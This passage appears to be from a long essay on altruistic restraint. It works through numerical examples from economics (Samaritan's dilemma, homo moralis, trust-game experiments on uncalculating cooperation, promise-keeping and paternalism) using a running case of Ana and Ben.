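Ana does better by supporting Ben whether or not he looks for work. He knows this, so he doesn't look, and she gets 3 instead of the 4 she would get if he did. If she could bind herself to support him only while he looks, he would get 3 by looking and 1 by not looking, so he would look. She would then get 4 instead of 3, and he would get 3 instead of 4. If she bound herself to give him nothing, he would look for work, but they would both be worse off, with 2 each. In Buchanan's passive version, she would rather not support someone who is working, so a firm refusal gets her the outcome she likes best.

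*Altruism and Strategic Courage* points out that the dilemma arises only if the altruistic helper also dislikes helping someone who does nothing in return. If Ana cared only about Ben's payoff, she would be happiest when he got 4, and his idleness wouldn't bother her.

Making support conditional may be sensible, but it is hardly restraint, because Ana would be choosing her conditions by how well they got Ben to look for work. Hayek's mine owner used wages in much the same way to get her workers to church. A restrained Ana could still set conditions for reasons other than changing what Ben does, for example because she could only afford to support him for a few months.

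In other cases, Ana can leave both herself and Ben better off by ignoring how he will respond. *Altruism and Time Consistency* (Lindbeck and Weibull, 1988) analyses how one person can free-ride on another's concern. The standard example is someone who saves too little because he expects help later. Suppose Ben earns 30 this year and nothing next year, when Ana will have 30. He rates the two years by multiplying what he spends in each, so he prefers to spend equal amounts in both. Next year Ana will want him to have half as much as she has, and she will give him enough to achieve that.

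If Ben saves nothing, Ana gives him 10 next year and keeps 20. He spends 30 this year and 10 next year, for a score of 300. If he saves 10, they have 40 between them next year, and he ends up with a third of it. He then spends 20 this year and 13.3 next year, for a score of only 267. Ana cuts her gift by 2 for every 3 he saves, so he saves nothing.

Now suppose Ana promises him exactly 10 whatever he does. He saves 10 and spends 20 in each year, for a score of 400. She still keeps 20, and she is glad he is better off. For this to work, she must commit to ignoring his savings, because once he has saved 10, she would prefer to cut her gift to 3.3. Like an agent with a path-specific objective, she acts as though his choice were fixed.

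Ana could do even better for herself by promising nothing. Ben would then save 15 and spend 15 a year, which is half of what she has and all she wants for him. But his score would fall to 225, which is less than he had when he relied on her. So Ana benefits from being able to commit, but Ben benefits only if she promises at least about 4.6. Lindbeck and Weibull suggest compulsory social security as a possible remedy for free-riding between individuals. In this example, forcing Ben to save 10 would make him worse off unless Ana's gift was also fixed.

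Dijkstra (2006), in *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid*, works out when it helps an altruist to move first. An altruist dealing with selfish people can get her favourite outcome by moving first if and only if each person's action directly affects only his own payoff, at least at the margin. Ben's saving meets this condition. She can get it by moving last if and only if the selfish person can't manipulate the price of his own payoff. Ben can manipulate it by spending everything this year. He is then poorer when Ana gives, so each pound does more good and she gives him more. If he couldn't do this, Ana might do just as well by waiting. For example, a selfish child may work hard for the family business if his parents will later share the profits so that he gets richer whenever the family does.

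### When more concern makes things worse

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue that altruism can leave everyone in a family worse off, partly because altruists are reluctant to punish betrayal. Being willing to punish helps in the weekly exchange of tips, where two selfish people who are likely enough to meet again can each get 3 a week by threatening to answer a lie with a lie.

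If Ana and Ben each value the other's payoff at 0.4 of their own, Ana won't carry out her threat. Once Ben misleads her, misleading him back is worth 1 + 0.4 × 1, or 1.4, to her, while staying honest is worth 0.4 × 5, or 2. But each is still tempted to mislead an honest friend, because that is worth 5 and honesty is worth only 3 + 0.4 × 3, or 4.2. If they exploit each other in alternate weeks, they get average payoffs of 2.5 each, when they could have had 3. They might find another punishment they were willing to carry out, but they care too much about each other to use the simplest one. The temptation would disappear only if each valued the other's payoff at more than about 0.67 of their own.

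Bernheim and Stark note that an altruist who foresees exploitation may also take actions she would otherwise avoid to discourage it. For instance, Ana might tie up her savings in a house she doesn't want so that she has nothing left to give Ben.

Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, consider what happens if everyone acts for everyone else. They use Berge equilibrium, in which each player's opponents together do whatever is best for that player, given what she does. In the exchange of tips, this makes both people honest. But problems arise when someone has to design a voting rule or other institution without knowing what people want. A rule is dictatorial if it always picks one particular person's favourite. Savva and colleagues prove that if people may rank the outcomes in any strict order, the only efficient rules that work reliably for such altruists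 are dictatorial, whereas three or more self-interested people can have efficient rules that aren't.

The theorem applies to an extreme kind of altruism. Savva and colleagues report that earlier studies, which modelled concern for others as part of people's preferences and required less of the institution, mostly reached more hopeful results. Still, the theorem gives some support to leaving people to pursue their own aims within common rules, even where everyone means well.

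### Whether restraint survives competition

Evolutionary models ask which preferences would spread if people with higher payoffs became more common, through having more children or more imitators. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider a large population whose members meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. They find that a mixture of self-interest and Kantian morality is stable. If π(x, y) is the payoff from strategy x against a partner who uses y, a person with this mixture, whom they call *homo moralis*, maximises

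u(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

The first part is her actual payoff, and the second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 for a selfish person to 1 for someone who considers only what would happen if both acted alike. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) also interprets κ as the probability with which she imagines each of the others switching to her strategy.

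The more often people meet others like themselves, the more moral the stable type is. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ, which is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type. The stable degree of morality, κ, equals σ. The index is often positive, because people tend to deal with relatives, neighbours and members of their own community.

To see why, suppose nearly everyone uses strategy y and a few newcomers use x. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an established resident otherwise, so she earns on average

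(1 − σ) × π(x, y) + σ × π(x, x)

This is what *homo moralis* maximises when κ equals σ. If the residents have that degree of morality, their strategy is the best reply to itself by this measure, and no small group of newcomers can earn more by behaving differently. The proof requires the residents' best reply to be unique.

In the tips example, if everyone is selfish and misleads everyone else, each gets 1. With σ at 0.5, a few people who were always honest would meet each other half the time and average 1.5, so they would spread. Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper shows how *homo moralis* behaves in a prisoner's dilemma when people may choose honesty with any probability. With the payoffs from the tips, the stable type always misleads if σ is 1/4 or less and is always honest if σ is 2/3 or more. At 0.5, it is honest with probability 2/3 and earns about 2.56. A newcomer would then earn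 only 2.5 by always being honest, or about 2.33 by always misleading.

So selfishness doesn't always win, even when nobody can recognise a cooperator. But people who meet at random do end up selfish, and complete honesty isn't always the winning strategy. The model is also of little use for judging restraint towards someone much weaker, because its players have the same options and payoffs, so each can suffer whatever the other might do. If Ana were so powerful that nobody could steer her, she might be content with a world in which everyone tried to steer everyone else.

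Researchers also disagree about whether evolution favours this kind of morality over ordinary altruism. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, point out that Alger and Weibull's moral type can count as stable merely because no equilibrium exists, and so there are no payoffs to compare. They consider two ways to close this loophole. Under the first, the moral type can behave very differently from an altruist, but altruists then do better and displace it. Under the second, altruists can't displace the moral type, but every equilibrium between moral types is also an equilibrium between altruists.

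In the tips example, sympathy can lead to the same behaviour as commitment. If Ana valued Ben's payoff half as much as her own, there would also be an equilibrium in which both were honest with probability 2/3. But a sympathetic Ana and a committed one behave differently when a lie would benefit Ben, so an evolutionary argument that can't distinguish them in symmetric games doesn't show that evolution would favour the commitment.

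Evolution can favour spite as well as kindness. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) reviews models in which people can see each other's preferences and adjust to them. In one example, two people fish in the same lake, and each makes it harder for the other to catch fish. If both are selfish, each earns 16. If one is spiteful, meaning she also wants the other to do badly, she fishes harder. Her neighbour anticipates this and fishes less, so she earns about 16.02 and he earns about 15. Spiteful people can therefore invade a selfish population. When one person's effort makes the other's more productive, a little altruism succeeds for a similar reason, since each works harder on seeing that the other cares.

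People can often choose whom they deal with, which changes the result again. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) finds that people who care only about the pair's total payoff can lose out because they accept a poor share of it, while selfish people can lose out because they may get stuck in inefficient arrangements. Someone who puts the highest total first and her own share second avoids both problems, as long as people can recognise each other's type. When they can't, she may lose her advantage, because she can't be sure that a new partner will behave as agreed. The type that still does well, which Wang and Wu call parochial, values only dealings with its own kind and aims for the highest total within them. Its restraint would not help Ben if he belonged to another group.

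### What restraint costs

Restraint means accepting some mistakes that Ana could have prevented. Suppose she knows that the course suits Ben. If he errs one time in five, leaving such decisions to him gives him an average of 3.2 instead of 4, a loss of 0.8 per decision. He may learn something from a badly chosen course, but much less from a mistake he can't undo, such as signing away his pension.

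In an emergency, the delay from asking can do more harm. With Ana's original figures, Ben is better off by 2 if she asks him than if she enrols him, so she should ask unless the delay harms him by more than 2. If she is 90% sure of what he needs, that threshold falls to 0.5. When water is coming through his ceiling and he is on a plane, she can reasonably assume that he would want her to force the door. Most rules of restraint allow this, but someone who takes such a rule seriously will probably hesitate longer than someone who never asks, and will sometimes wait when there is no time to.

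Rivals who manipulate can take advantage of Ana's honesty. Suppose she has told Ben everything about the two jobs, and there is a 50% chance that he will choose the city. The home firm then tells him, falsely, that the city firm is about to close, and the chance falls to 20%. On Ana's ratings, this lowers Ben's expected welfare from 8.0 to 6.8. She can deny the story, but Ben can't check it, and her denial raises the chance only to 35%, which gives him 7.4. If she lied about the home firm instead, the chance would rise to 80%, which would give him 9.2. By her estimates, her honesty now leaves him 1.8 worse off than lying would, compared with 1.6 when nobody else was trying to steer him.

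Competition can drive honest people out of a market even if none of them becomes dishonest. If customers can't tell which recruiters are honest, the manipulative ones fill more posts and grow, while the honest ones lose business and close. Honest recruiters do better where customers come back, talk to each other or can check what they were told. Where customers can do none of these things, honest recruiters need someone to restrain their competitors too. If enforced, a law against false claims about jobs would take away the manipulators' advantage and burden honest recruiters very little.

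## What do experiments show about restraint and trust?

Ana gains from her honesty only if Ben can tell what kind of person she is and treats her better for it. Economists and psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly with strangers who play for small sums online or in a laboratory. Many use the trust game, in which one player decides how much of his money to send to another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player decides how much to give back. If Ben sends Ana 10p, she receives 30p, and he gains if she returns more than a third of it. Researchers use the amount he sends as a measure of his trust and the share she returns as a measure of her trustworthiness.

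### Leaving people free to give less

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) describes an experiment with pairs of strangers. One person, the agent, decided how much to give up for the other, the principal, who gained more from each unit than the agent lost. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a minimum or leave the amount to the agent. A principal who expects only selfishness should always require a minimum, because selfish agents give as little as they can. But most agents gave less to a principal who required a minimum than to one who left them free. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

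A minimum also makes selfish agents give more, so the principal may gain or lose overall. Suppose three agents in ten are selfish and the other seven would freely give 20, but four of those seven resent being controlled and give only the minimum when one is set.

| Minimum | Three selfish agents give | Four resentful agents give | Three easy-going agents give | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 14 |
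| 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 13 |
| 18 | 18 | 18 | 20 | 18.6 |

With a low minimum, the principal's loss from the resentful agents exceeds the gain from the selfish ones, but a high minimum leaves the resentful agents little to withhold. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, too, the principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control got stricter.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium minimums from Falk and Kosfeld's experiment four times, with 476 people from student subject pools. They largely confirmed that some agents hold back when controlled, but the loss was usually too small to significantly undermine the benefits of control. Participants' answers to Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about motivation in imaginary workplaces, however, did resemble the original ones. To find out why, the researchers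 ran another version in which 228 people received a flat fee however they played, and there the loss from holding back significantly outweighed the benefits of control. Surveys that ask people how much they would resent control may therefore overstate what that resentment costs a real employer.

These experiments concern open control, where the agent knows about the minimum and can respond to it. Ben, by contrast, can't resent Ana for hiding a drawback until he finds out. The experiments also don't distinguish a principal who respects the agent's freedom from one who has worked out that free agents give more. The results therefore support instrumental restraint at most, and the repeat experiments weakened that support.

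### Helping without checking the cost

Only an instrumental Ana needs to know whether Ben will check a tip, so Ben might learn something about her if she doesn't try to find out. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar idea in two experiments. In one, people could look up the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, the researchers timed how long people thought about the cost. People were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Those who did so were trusted more by observers than people who calculated first, and they were also more trustworthy.

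*Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* (Engeler and Raihani, 2024) repeated and extended this work with 13,073 people in the UK, following a plan that a journal had accepted before the data were collected. In the first experiment, a potential helper had 10p and learned that someone else had sent 10p to a partner, who kept all of it after it was tripled. She could give the victim 15p, which would cost her between nothing and 10p, and she could look up the cost before deciding. It was always 5p. She then played a trust game with an observer, who in half the cases could take into account whether she had looked. The victim didn't exist, and the researchers recruited only people who had agreed in advance that studies might mislead them.

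Among potential helpers, 78% looked up the cost when observers couldn't learn whether they had looked, compared with 69% when observers could. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about three in ten of those who declined to look in front of an observer would have looked in private.

Although some people avoided looking just to make a good impression, not looking was still a sign of trustworthiness. Helpers who hadn't looked returned 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for those who had. An observer who sent all 10p could expect 14.6p back from a helper who hadn't looked and 13.1p from one who had.

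It is less clear that observers acted on this. They sent 63.4% of their money to helpers who hadn't looked and 60.6% to those who had. That difference was not statistically significant, though a Bayesian analysis gave it some support. Slightly less than half of observers got at least seven of eight comprehension questions right, and among them the gap was larger (68.3% against 62.7%) and statistically significant. Both kinds of helper returned well over a third on average, so someone who cared only about average winnings would have sent everything to either of them.

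Being trusted more also doesn't necessarily leave a helper better off. Suppose she would pay up to 6p to help the victim, and thinks every cost from 0 to 10p is equally likely. If she looks at the cost first, she helps only when it is below 6p, and gains an average of 1.8p by her own valuation. If she helps without looking, she gains an average of 1p, so not looking costs her 0.8p. Observers send her about 0.28p more for not looking, which the experimenter turns into 0.85p, and she keeps roughly half of that, or 0.4p. If we use the larger gap, from the observers who understood the game best, she keeps about 0.8p and breaks even. She would do better if observers also sent less to people who looked and then refused to help, but in a single game the rewards of seeming uncalculating are modest.

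Engeler and Raihani also let people pay to punish the partner who had kept the money. Observers didn't trust punishers more for acting without checking what the punishment would cost them. If anything, observers sent slightly more money to punishers who had checked.

In another experiment, helpers knew what helping would cost them but not how much it would benefit the victim, which could be anything from 1p to 30p. This is closer to Ana's calculations about Ben, because a helper who checks is finding out about her effect on someone else. Observers sent 63.1% of their money to helpers who didn't check the benefit and 61.5% to those who did, and the difference wasn't significant. So there is little sign that people distrust someone for working out how much good she will do. But the victim only receives money and makes no decision that the helper could predict or influence, so the experiment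 can't show how people feel about someone who works out what to say to them.

Concern for appearances can make people less careful. Engeler and Raihani expected punishers to check how much harm they would do more often when observed, since checking would make them look considerate. Across all participants, being observed did not increase checking. Among those who understood the rules best, 75% checked in private but only 64% did when observed, apparently because some people care more about looking decisive than about knowing how much harm they will do.

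Later studies give mixed support to Jordan and colleagues' *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments that a leading scientific journal had published between 2015 and 2018. To choose them, they had 162 social scientists bet on which of 41 results would hold up, then took the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 at random. Of the 26 results, 54% held up, and the new effects averaged 45% of the original size. FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists the project's attempt to repeat Jordan and colleagues' study as a failure, but that is a single verdict on a paper that makes several claims. Engeler and Raihani's data give good support to the claim that uncalculating helpers are more trustworthy,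 and weaker support to the claim that people trust them more.

Observers also need to know whether a kind act was meant to influence them. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, first had people split a sum of money with someone who had to accept whatever they offered. Only some knew that a trust game would follow and that their choice might matter in it. Before the trust game, some could only reveal or conceal their actual split, while others could claim anything. A generous split earned the most trust when the person hadn't known about the later game when making it and couldn't lie about it afterwards. People who had been mean lied about it when they could, and then proved untrustworthy.

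This suggests that Ben could learn more about Ana from her past behaviour than from any test he set her. He could find out how she treated people before she had a reason to impress him, ideally from someone other than Ana.

### Refusing to sacrifice one for many

Other experiments measure how much people trust someone after learning how that person would resolve a moral dilemma. Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published five such studies in 2016, in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments*, using dilemmas like the footbridge case. Participants rated people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and trustworthy than people who would, and sent the refusers more money in trust games. The argument about the two surgeons relies on patients reacting this way.

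*The costs of being consequentialist*, by Everett and other colleagues, separates two consequentialist attitudes. Instrumental harm means accepting harm to some people for the benefit of others. Impartial beneficence means giving a stranger's welfare as much weight as a friend's, which needn't involve harming anyone. One of the studies added a trust game to see whether people's stated preferences affected how they treated a partner. Participants held impartiality against someone more when judging them as a potential friend than as a potential political leader. This fits the earlier worry about consequentialist friends such as Railton's Juan, whereas favouring friends makes someone a worse leader.

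*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021) is the largest test of the distinction. Everett, Clara Colombatto and many others questioned nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries about dilemmas from the COVID-19 pandemic. People had less trust in leaders who accepted instrumental harm and more trust in leaders who favoured impartial beneficence. So people seem to object to someone who would use a person to achieve the greatest total good, rather than to the aim itself.

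The preference for people who refuse has exceptions, as the title of *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* suggests. In that paper, Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023) point out that earlier researchers had used a narrow set of dilemmas and hadn't tested whether it matters, for example, that the harm is fatal. Ana's deception of Ben is very different from killing a man on a bridge, because nobody dies and the person she wrongs is the one she is trying to help. These results are therefore only indirect evidence of how Ben would react.

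*People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compares people who would drop someone through a trapdoor to save others with people who wouldn't. Players in a trust game expected the second group to be more trustworthy, but it wasn't. By contrast, the helpers who didn't check the cost did return more money. This may be because those helpers risked their own money, whereas refusing to open an imaginary trapdoor risks nothing.

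People might reward a firm rule even if following it does nobody any good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* presents a model in which people decide whether to contribute to a group project, and others then decide whom to trust. Patient people are more likely both to contribute and to repay trust later, so contributing is evidence of trustworthiness. Observers can't be sure whether someone who didn't contribute had a good excuse, and they can either take the excuse into account (flexible judgement) or ignore it (rigid judgement). In the model, which kind of judgement emerges doesn't depend on how much good the project does. People contribute because it earns them trust, and would do so even if the project were worthless, as with some displays of loyalty. If this is right, the trust that Ana earns by never lying is weak evidence that her rule is good for anyone.

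Simon Myers and Jim Everett extended the work on dilemmas to artificial advisers in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (2025), which reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 people. Participants trusted moral advice from an AI system less than advice from a human. They were especially wary of utilitarian advice, whether it came from a human or an AI, and they expected AI systems to give it. Even when they agreed with an AI's decision, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more than with a human adviser. However, participants were responding to descriptions of advisers, and people who have used a system for months may judge it by how its advice has turned out.

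### Keeping a promise

If Ana has promised Ben a full account of the two jobs, she may keep her word because she gave it, or because she would feel guilty about disappointing him. The economist Christoph Vanberg separated these motives in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008). In his experiment, one member of each pair can either take 14 and leave his partner with nothing, or take 10 and give her a 5 in 6 chance of 12. If she gets nothing, she can't tell whether he was selfish or she was unlucky.

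The pairs first exchanged messages, and many people promised to choose the generous option. Vanberg then gave half of them new partners. The person making the choice knew about the switch and could see what someone else had promised his new partner. The new partner didn't know about the switch, so she expected just as much as if he had made the promise himself. About three-quarters of people were generous when they had made the promise themselves, compared with little more than half when somebody else had made it. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing others, the switch should have made no difference.

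In *Promises and Expectations* (2017), Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer varied how much people could rely on a promise they had received. People who had made promises were more generous when the recipient expected more.

Suppose Ben expects Ana to lie whatever she has promised. If she only wants to avoid disappointing him, she no longer has a reason to be honest, but she still has one if she cares about keeping her word. Vanberg's result suggests that many people care at least somewhat about keeping their word, even to a stranger who could never catch them breaking it. But he observed brief encounters over small sums, and a person who gives up 4 to keep a promise might not give up a year's salary. Even when keeping a promise to their partner cost only 4, roughly a quarter of those who had made one broke it.

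### Deciding for someone else

In the experiments so far, people mostly reacted to someone who was or wasn't acting in her own interest. Ana's first mistake was different, because she deceived Ben for his own good. Sandro Ambuehl, Douglas Bernheim and Axel Ockenfels studied this motive in *What Motivates Paternalism?* (2021). They let some participants decide which sets of payments on different dates others could choose from. These "choice architects" often removed the options that paid less but sooner, believing that this would benefit the choosers, even when they could have offered advice instead.

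Participants seemed to be trying to bring others' choices closer to the ones they would ideally make themselves. Protecting people from the temptation of immediate cash does not fully explain their decisions, because they also removed impatient options when every payment was delayed. They did not mainly remove options that they themselves found hard to resist, either. Participants who restricted others more in the laboratory also tended to support real paternalistic policies.

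The earlier calculations treated any error in Ana's ratings of Ben's two possible lives as random. If she is like the choice architects, her ratings may instead describe the life she thinks she ought to want. Asking a friend to check them wouldn't help much if the friend had the same ideals.

*Free to Fail?* (2023), by Björn Bartling, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues, reports two large experiments with members of the American public. Each participant could intervene on behalf of someone who misunderstood the available options and was about to choose against their own preferences. Only a minority of participants were willing to take the choice away, but a large majority were willing to provide the missing information. It made little difference whether the person was to blame for the mistake.

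Most of these participants did roughly what the honest Ana does, even though overriding the choice would have given the person what he wanted. The choice architects were more willing to interfere, perhaps because they saw a problem that information would do less to solve. Someone who has misread the options will probably correct himself when he learns the facts, so respecting his freedom does little harm. But someone who understands the options and still wants the money early may take it despite any advice. Ana will be in the second situation if she tells Ben everything and he still prefers to stay at home.
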